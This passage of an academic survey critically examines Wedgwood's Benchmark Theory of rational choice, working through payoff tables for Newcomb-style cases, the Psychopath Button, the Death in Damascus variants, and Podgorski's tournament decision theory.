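Podgorski has a different worry about Joyce's approach. Deliberation ends in probabilities about what you will do, which seems to settle what to believe rather than what to choose. You could use those probabilities to randomise your choice, but Khan notes that this requires a suitable chance device.

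### Noonan's argument that two-boxers must press the button

BT combines two-boxing in Newcomb's problem with refraining in the Psychopath Button. Noonan, in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, argues that you can't have both. His argument goes through a series of cases:

1. A Blue Button kills all psychopaths for a small fee, and pressing it is no evidence that you are one. If you are confident enough that you aren't a psychopath, you should press it rather than refrain.
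2. A Death's Head Button does the same thing for free, but pressing it is strong evidence that you are a psychopath. If you had to press one of the two buttons, a two-boxer should say that you must press this one, because it saves you the fee whether or not you are a psychopath.
3. Now you can press either button or refrain. The Blue Button is better than refraining, and the Death's Head Button is better than the Blue Button. So unless every option is irrational, it is rational to press the Death's Head Button.
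4. Take away the Blue Button. Losing an inferior option can't make the Death's Head Button irrational, so it is still rational to press it. But this is now Egan's original case.

Noonan rejects two-boxing because he thinks that pressing the button in Egan's case is plainly irrational. Someone who accepts two-boxing could instead conclude that pressing is rational. Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. Noonan takes the form of his argument from a later paper in which Ahmed concludes that you should press.

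The first two steps hold under BT because the states are independent of the choice in the first and one option is dominant in the second. But in a choice between refraining and pressing the Death's Head Button, BT favours refraining. Its verdicts on pairs of options are therefore cyclic.

Wedgwood can reject the third step. He excludes dominated options before comparing the others, so he would drop the Blue Button and then choose to refrain. Refraining would be the best of the three options even though it loses to the Blue Button when those are the only two. Noonan thinks this can't happen, because a third option gives you no new reason to prefer refraining to the Blue Button. Wedgwood answers that a choice with different options is a different choice, and that an option's merits depend on all the serious alternatives. Anyone who finds Noonan's principle obvious will count this against the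 theory.

Noonan himself points out that a two-boxer can say, before choosing, that she will get more than she would have got by one-boxing, whatever is in the opaque box. Someone about to press the button can't say anything similar, since pressing is worse if she is a psychopath. Noonan uses this difference to show that pressing is irrational even if you are confident that you will refrain. But a benchmark theorist can also use it to explain why the argument for two-boxing doesn't carry over to the button.

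### Where BT and EDT disagree

So far, BT has mostly agreed with EDT about unstable choices, but Wedgwood gives an example where they disagree. You must take one of two boxes, Left or Right, and a reliable predictor has filled them based on which one she expected you to take.

| | She predicted Left | She predicted Right |
|---|---|---|
| Value of taking Left | 100 | 1,000 |
| Value of taking Right | 120 | 500 |
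| Benchmark | 110 | 750 |
| Comparative value of Left | −10 | +250 |
| Comparative value of Right | +10 | −250 |

BT favours Left, which scores −10, over Right, which scores −250. EDT favours Right, because you can expect $500 from it and only $100 from Left. CDT favours Left unless you are more than about 96 per cent sure that the predictor expected you to take Left.

Wedgwood finds BT's verdict acceptable and thinks that taking Right would be managing the news. He also reports that many of the philosophers he asked disagreed, understandably. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer gives up the prospect of a million dollars, but she knows that she has chosen the better option in either state. Here, if you take Left, you expect to get $400 less than you would expect if you took Right, and you also expect that Right would have given you $20 more. The only consideration in favor of Left is that taking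 Right would have been a bigger mistake.

*Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* creates a similar problem for BT by changing one number in the Psychopath Button. If you aren't a psychopath, killing all the psychopaths is now worth +100 to you instead of +10. Pressing still has a shortfall of 90, but refraining now has one of 100. The scores are −45 for pressing and −50 for refraining, so under BT you should press. Under EDT you should still refrain, and under CDT you should press if your probability of being a psychopath is below about 0.53.

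Schwarz doesn't share Egan's intuition that pressing is definitely wrong in the original case. But he says that to the extent he feels its pull, it is because pressing is virtually guaranteed to kill him, which is just as true when the prize is 100. A benchmark theorist could reply that if you refrain, you almost certainly give up something worth more to you than your life. But you almost certainly wouldn't get it by pressing either. So if the intuition about the original button supports BT, the same intuition about this one seems to count against it.

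### When both options are ratifiable

BT can also disagree with EDT when each option looks better on the supposition that you choose it. *Tournament Decision Theory* gives an example with two boxes, A and B. If the predictor expected you to choose A, she put $10,000 in A. If she expected you to choose B, she put $1,000 in B and also paid a million dollars into your bank account yesterday. In thousands of dollars, the figures are:

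| | She predicted A | She predicted B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of choosing A | 10 | 1,000 |
| Value of choosing B | 0 | 1,001 |
| Benchmark | 5 | 1,000.5 |
| Comparative value of A | +5 | −0.5 |
| Comparative value of B | −5 | +0.5 |

A scores +5 and B scores +0.5, so BT requires you to choose A. EDT requires B, by 1,001 to 10. CDT requires A if you think the probability that she predicted A is above 1/11, and B if you think it is lower.

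Podgorski reports that Bassett, who discussed a case with this structure in 2015, thinks both options are rational. Podgorski is willing to accept A as the only rational choice. He can't see why B alone would be rational unless you should act to get good news about things you can't control. This is a good reason not to require B, but it doesn't show that B is irrational. By Wedgwood's standard, B would almost certainly be objectively right if you chose it.

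Podgorski mentions a rule that would accommodate Bassett's judgement: you may choose either option if both are ratifiable, and you compare the margins between them only if neither is. A benchmark theorist could adopt the same rule, but ratifiability would then matter in some cases, even though Wedgwood argued that a rational choice doesn't need to be ratifiable.

### Moving the benchmark

Another way to permit both options is to move the benchmark. Podgorski says that the benchmark's position doesn't much matter when there are only two options, because their ranking stays the same wherever it is. But the ranking can change if you measure from the worst or the best option in each state.

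| Benchmark | Psychopath Button (+10): press | Refrain | Boxes: A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst option | 0 | 0 | +10 | +1 |
| Midpoint | −45 | −5 | +5 | +0.5 |
| Best option | −90 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Measuring from the worst option makes the original Psychopath Button a tie, so BT would no longer forbid pressing. Measuring from the best option still forbids pressing and also permits both boxes, which matches Bassett's intuition. Wedgwood rejects this benchmark because, when the chosen option is the best, it ignores how much better that option is than the other. Bassett's reaction suggests this isn't such an obvious fault.

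Using the best option as the benchmark wouldn't help with Left and Right or with Schwarz's version of the Psychopath Button. When your choice settles which state you are in and neither option is ratifiable, the theory favours the option that falls less far short of the benchmark, as long as the benchmark is above the worst option.

With weaker evidence, the benchmark's position can also matter between the extremes. Suppose that 15 per cent of people who would press Egan's original button are psychopaths, and 2 per cent of people who would refrain are. With the benchmark at the midpoint, pressing scores −2.5 and refraining scores −4, so you should press. If you move the benchmark three-quarters of the way from the worst option to the best, pressing scores −8 and refraining scores −6.9, so you should refrain.

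## Choices with three or more options

In Dicing with Death, a three-option case that Arif Ahmed published in 2014, you face Death in Damascus again, but for a fee of 1 you can let a coin that Death can't predict choose your city. BT recommends the coin, which is an attractive verdict. With Podgorski's payoffs, the coin is worth 499 wherever Death is waiting, because it gives you an even chance of surviving.

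| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying in Aleppo | 0 | 1000 |
| Value of going to Damascus | 1000 | 0 |
| Value of the coin | 499 | 499 |
| Benchmark | 499.67 | 499.67 |
| Comparative value of staying | −499.67 | +500.33 |
| Comparative value of going | +500.33 | −499.67 |
| Comparative value of the coin | −0.67 | −0.67 |

If you choose a city yourself, Death will almost certainly be there, so each city scores −499.67. The coin scores −0.67, so on the benchmark theory you should pay for it. EDT gives the same result, since the coin has an expected value of 499 and each city has an expected value of 0.

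CDT tells you not to pay, just as it never permits taking the envelope in the Frustrater, because at least one city always has an expected utility of 500 or more. Schwarz's *Dicing with death* illustrates this with someone completely undecided. She thinks either city would give her an even chance of surviving, so she sees no benefit in buying the same chance from the coin. Joyce's version of CDT doesn't help, because it leaves her evenly split between the cities, with each worth 500. Ahmed thinks that in a deadly game of hide-and-seek, you are better off against someone who can't predict where you will hide.

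### How a bad option can change the verdict

In other cases, averaging over all the options causes problems. Wedgwood points out that you always have dreadful options you never think about, such as giving all your money to the politician you most despise. He shows that including them can reverse BT's ranking of Left over Right in his two-box example.

He simply stipulates the comparative values, but a small calculation explains the reversal. Suppose you add n options that are each worth −100,000 whatever the predictor expected. Then:

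score(Left) − score(Right) = −400 + 1,280/(n + 2)

The −400 is the gap in EDT, and the other term is the difference between the two benchmarks. With no extra options, Left is ahead by 240. With one extra option, it is ahead by about 27, and with two it is behind by 80. These figures don't depend on how bad the extra options are, because each one is worth the same in both states. Adding one brings the benchmarks closer together, which moves BT's verdicts towards EDT's.

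In Newcomb's problem, adding a single option is enough to make the theory recommend one-boxing. Suppose you can also walk away with nothing, and the predictor is never wrong. The benchmarks are then 667,000 if the opaque box is full and about 333 if it is empty, so one-boxing scores 333,000 and two-boxing scores about 667.

The verdict on the Psychopath Button is just as easy to overturn. Schwarz adds an option worth −210 if you are a psychopath and −10 if you aren't. Pressing then scores +10 and refraining scores 0, so BT recommends pressing. With the plain average, one bad option can reverse either verdict that BT was supposed to combine.

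### The Babylon cases

*Tournament Decision Theory* adds a third city, Babylon, to the version of Death in Damascus in which your friends and family live in Aleppo. In the new case, called Sister from Babylon, Death's sadistic brother will torture and kill you if you reach Babylon. If you set out for Babylon when Death expected you to stay in Aleppo, his sister will catch you on the road and take you back to Death. If Death expected you to go to Babylon, he will leave you to his brother and go to Aleppo.

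| | Death expected Aleppo | Death expected Damascus | Death expected Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of Aleppo | 100 | 1100 | 100 |
| Value of Damascus | 1000 | 0 | 1000 |
| Value of Babylon | 100 | −500 | −500 |
| Benchmark | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Comparative value of Aleppo | −300 | +900 | −100 |
| Comparative value of Damascus | +600 | −200 | +800 |
| Comparative value of Babylon | −300 | −700 | −700 |

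The scores are −300 for Aleppo, −200 for Damascus and −700 for Babylon, so BT requires you to go to Damascus. Without Babylon as an option, BT requires you to stay in Aleppo. Babylon is never better than either of the other cities, but adding it lowers the benchmark by 350 in the state that choosing Damascus indicates, and by only 150 in the state that choosing Aleppo indicates.

In Reunion in Babylon, BT requires you to choose the dominated city itself, Babylon. Death's relatives are gathering there. If Death expected you in Babylon, one of them will bring you to him wherever you go. If he expected you elsewhere, they will kill you only if you go to Babylon.

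| | Death expected Aleppo | Death expected Damascus | Death expected Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of Aleppo | 100 | 1100 | −1 |
| Value of Damascus | 1000 | 0 | −1 |
| Value of Babylon | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Benchmark | 366.33 | 366.33 | −1 |

Aleppo scores about −266, Damascus about −366 and Babylon 0. Choosing Babylon indicates that you are doomed, and if you are doomed, no option is better than any other. Benchmark theory doesn't take into account how bad that state is, so it gives no reason to reject Babylon.

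Measuring each option against the best option in each state would solve the first problem but not the second. In Sister from Babylon, adding a dominated city can't raise the best value in any state, so Aleppo still ranks first, with −900 against −1100. But in Reunion, Babylon still scores 0, higher than the other two cities' −900 and −1100.

Podgorski notes that Reunion has the structure of the three-option smoking lesion, a case that Egan credits to Anil Gupta. You can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. Because of how various lesions are distributed, cigar smokers would usually do better with cigarettes, and cigarette smokers with cigars. Both would do worse if they didn't smoke at all. Non-smokers are usually best off as they are. Not smoking is therefore the only ratifiable option, but Egan thinks it would be irrational to choose it for that reason.

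BT's verdict depends on the values assigned to the options. Suppose that, for smokers, the better kind of tobacco is worth 10, the worse kind 2 and not smoking 0, while for non-smokers not smoking is worth 1 and either kind of tobacco 0. If your choice settles which group you are in, each kind of tobacco scores −2 and not smoking scores about +0.67, so you shouldn't smoke. If the worse kind is worth 8 instead of 2, each kind scores +2, so you should smoke one or the other.

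### Excluding options before taking the average

Before averaging the options to calculate the benchmarks, Wedgwood proposes excluding any option that you are virtually certain you will never choose, and any option that another option dominates, even weakly. This removes Babylon from both cases, so BT favours Aleppo again.

He also sketches a more lenient version, in which the average of any group of the remaining options can serve as the benchmark. You drop an option only if it comes top on none of these benchmarks, and repeat this until you can't drop any more. You may choose any option that is left.

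The first exclusion is hard to defend. As Schwarz points out, we can stipulate that you aren't certain you will avoid the bad option. Wedgwood can't reply that people are always certain they will avoid irrational options, because then they wouldn't need a decision theory. The exclusion also makes your predictions about your own choice matter again, which BT was supposed to avoid. Taken literally, it would exclude two-boxing in Newcomb's problem for someone who is virtually certain she will one-box.

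Podgorski complains that excluding dominated options is ad hoc, since EDT would also favour two-boxing if it had such a rule. He adds that we can normally ignore terrible options because considering them wouldn't change our decision, whereas Wedgwood's rule ignores them because it would. Schwarz objects that the rule removes one-boxing before BT has assessed it. Many philosophers think one-boxing is rational, so he thinks a decision theory should show what is wrong with it.

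Wedgwood has an answer to the charge that the rule is ad hoc. Under BT, a dominated option already loses any two-option comparison with the option that dominates it, as long as no probability is zero. This is not true of EDT, so the rule fits BT better than it fits EDT.

His condition about zero probabilities matters for weakly dominated options, though. Suppose you and another player each choose A or B, and you each get 1 if you both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, because neither of you could do better by switching alone. Some stricter solutions rule it out. If you are certain that the other player will choose B whatever you do, A and B also tie under BT's formula, but the exclusion rule still forbids B because A weakly dominates it.

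Briggs raised a different problem, which Schwarz and Podgorski both take up. An option can be almost dominated without being dominated. If the value of Babylon in Reunion rises from −1 to −0.99999999999 in the state where Death expected you there, nothing dominates Babylon any more, so the rule doesn't exclude it and BT requires you to go there. If a mosquito bite in Babylon cancelled that tiny improvement, the rule would exclude Babylon again. Podgorski finds it bizarre that such a small change could turn a required option into one that doesn't deserve consideration. The rule also fails to exclude not smoking in the three-option smoking lesion, because that is the best option for non-smokers.

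### Schwarz's red and green buttons

In *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, you can press a red button, press a green button or press neither. Your duplicate twin has the same options in another room, and you are confident that your twin will make the same choice as you. Your payoffs in dollars are:

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of red | 5 | 30 | 200 |
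| Value of green | 55 | 0 | 40 |
| Value of neither | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Benchmark | 40 | 30 | 100 |
| Comparative value of red | −35 | 0 | +100 |
| Comparative value of green | +15 | −30 | −60 |
| Comparative value of neither | +20 | +30 | −40 |

Red scores −35, green −30 and neither −40, so green comes out best under BT when the benchmark is the plain average. But green always gives you less than the $60 you are certain to get by pressing neither. Schwarz asks what justifies Wedgwood in excluding green when BT's own principles rank it first.

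Excluding green doesn't give the sensible answer either. The benchmark becomes 32.5 if your twin presses red and 130 if your twin presses neither. Pressing red then scores −27.5 and pressing neither scores −70, so under BT you should press red. You would be giving up a sure $60 to press a button from which you expect $5.

BT favors red because, if you press neither, you can expect that red would have given you $140 more, while if you press red, you can expect that pressing neither would have given you only $55 more. The problem therefore goes beyond a third option distorting the average. A benchmark theorist who accepts Left over Right could also accept red, but red is harder to accept when the alternative is a guaranteed $60.

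Briggs's point applies here as well. If we add a state of negligible probability in which pressing green pays $100 and pressing neither still pays $60, nothing dominates green any more and the scores hardly change. So even with the exclusion rule, BT recommends pressing green, which would almost certainly get you nothing.

Schwarz also changes the payoffs so that no option is dominated or nearly dominated:

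| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of red | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Value of green | 0 | 10 | −40 |
| Value of neither | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Benchmark | 5 | 5 | −10 |

Pressing red and pressing green each score +5, and pressing neither scores +10. Under BT, you should therefore press neither button and expect nothing, even though you could expect $10 from pressing either one. Pressing neither scores so high because it is evidence that you are in a state where pressing green would have been disastrous.

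This verdict also conflicts with Wedgwood's account of the objectively right choice. If you press red or green, you can be confident that no alternative is better in the actual state, but if you press neither, you can be confident that red would have been better. Wedgwood's more lenient version of BT permits all three options, including pressing neither, which you can expect to be wrong.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

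Many decision theorists accept the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should never change how the existing options rank against each other. Wedgwood uses a choice between three boxes to show that BT can't satisfy it. In one state, Box B contains $2,000 and the others are empty. In the other, A contains $900, C contains $1,800 and B is empty. Taking A or B makes the second state 90 per cent likely, while taking C makes the first state 90 per cent likely.

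When only two boxes are available, BT favours A over B, B over C, and C over A. So whichever box it favours when all three are available, it would favour one of the others in a choice between just those two. With the plain average, BT favours A, which scores about −67. But C weakly dominates A, so Wedgwood's exclusion rule removes A, and BT then favours B. You can expect $810 from A and $200 from B.

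Wedgwood rejects the principle because he thinks that a choice with different options is a different choice, and that you need to rank only the options in the choice you face. He accepts a different principle, that how you rank some of your options should not depend on whether you are thinking about the rest. BT satisfies this principle because its benchmarks depend on which options you have, not on which of them you are thinking about.

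A theorem of Podgorski's supports Wedgwood here. Suppose a theory gives every option an overall value, based on how good each option would be on the supposition that you choose it or one of the others. If a third option can never change how two options compare, the comparison can depend only on each option's expected utility given that you choose it, which is the value EDT uses. So anyone who wants to base overall values on these suppositions and still favour two-boxing has to either let a third option change how two others compare or give up the idea of a single overall value.

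Schwarz agrees that new options can sometimes matter, but he objects that under BT they matter in particular cases where they clearly shouldn't. Wedgwood says that insane options shouldn't make a difference, so his defence still depends on a satisfactory way of excluding them.

### Options as voters

*Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* takes its title from an analogy in which each option is both a candidate and a voter. Option A's vote ranks all the options by the expected utility they would have if you chose A. As Podgorski restates it, Briggs's result is that no overall ranking can always satisfy both of these principles:

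- If every vote puts A at least level with B, and at least one puts A ahead, then A ranks above B.
- How A and B rank against each other depends only on the votes of A and B.

To see the conflict, suppose A and B tie in both A's vote and B's vote. The first principle then ranks A above B if C's vote puts A ahead, and B above A if it puts B ahead. But under the second principle, C's vote can't affect how A and B compare.

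With the plain average, BT satisfies the second principle but violates the first. In Schwarz's first case, it ranks "green" above "neither", although "neither" is ahead of "green" in all three votes.

Wedgwood replies that BT gives no reason to accept the first principle. He judges each option by how strongly its own vote favors it, as in a debate where the candidates who make the best case for themselves win. This reply is reasonable when an option loses only because of other options' votes, but it is less convincing for green, since even green's own vote puts neither option ahead. Wedgwood's exclusion rule also brings back part of the first principle, because an option that is better in every state is ahead in every vote.

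### Tournament decision theory

Podgorski's alternative, tournament decision theory, keeps BT's way of comparing two options but never calculates a benchmark for the whole set. You compare every pair of options as if no others were available, and note which option wins. Under Podgorski's rule, you may then choose any option in the "top cycle", the smallest group of options in which every member beats every option outside the group.

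In Dicing with Death, the coin beats both cities, so you should pay for it. In both Babylon cases, Aleppo beats Damascus and Babylon, so you should stay in Aleppo. The tiny improvement to Babylon doesn't change any of the results. More generally, an option that you aren't permitted to choose never affects which others you are permitted to choose, and the theory never requires you to choose a dominated option.

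It can still permit one, however. Podgorski discusses a case by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden in which a perfectly reliable demon has filled three crates:

| | Demon expected A | Demon expected B | Demon expected C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 1000 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of B | 1001 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, so you may choose any of the crates. If C weren't available, you would have to choose B, so adding C makes A permissible. Podgorski accepts this and thinks it is more plausible than requiring you to choose C. BT with the exclusion rule does require that, although C will almost certainly be empty. It removes A, which B weakly dominates, and then scores B at −0.5 and C at 0.

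Tournament decision theory also drops the idea that each option has a single score. It uses the size of the gaps to determine which option wins each pair, but then ignores how large each win was. This matters in Schwarz's first case, where pressing red beats pressing neither by 42.5, pressing neither beats pressing green by 40, and pressing green beats pressing red by only 10. The three options form a cycle, so the theory permits pressing green, even though pressing neither would certainly give you more.
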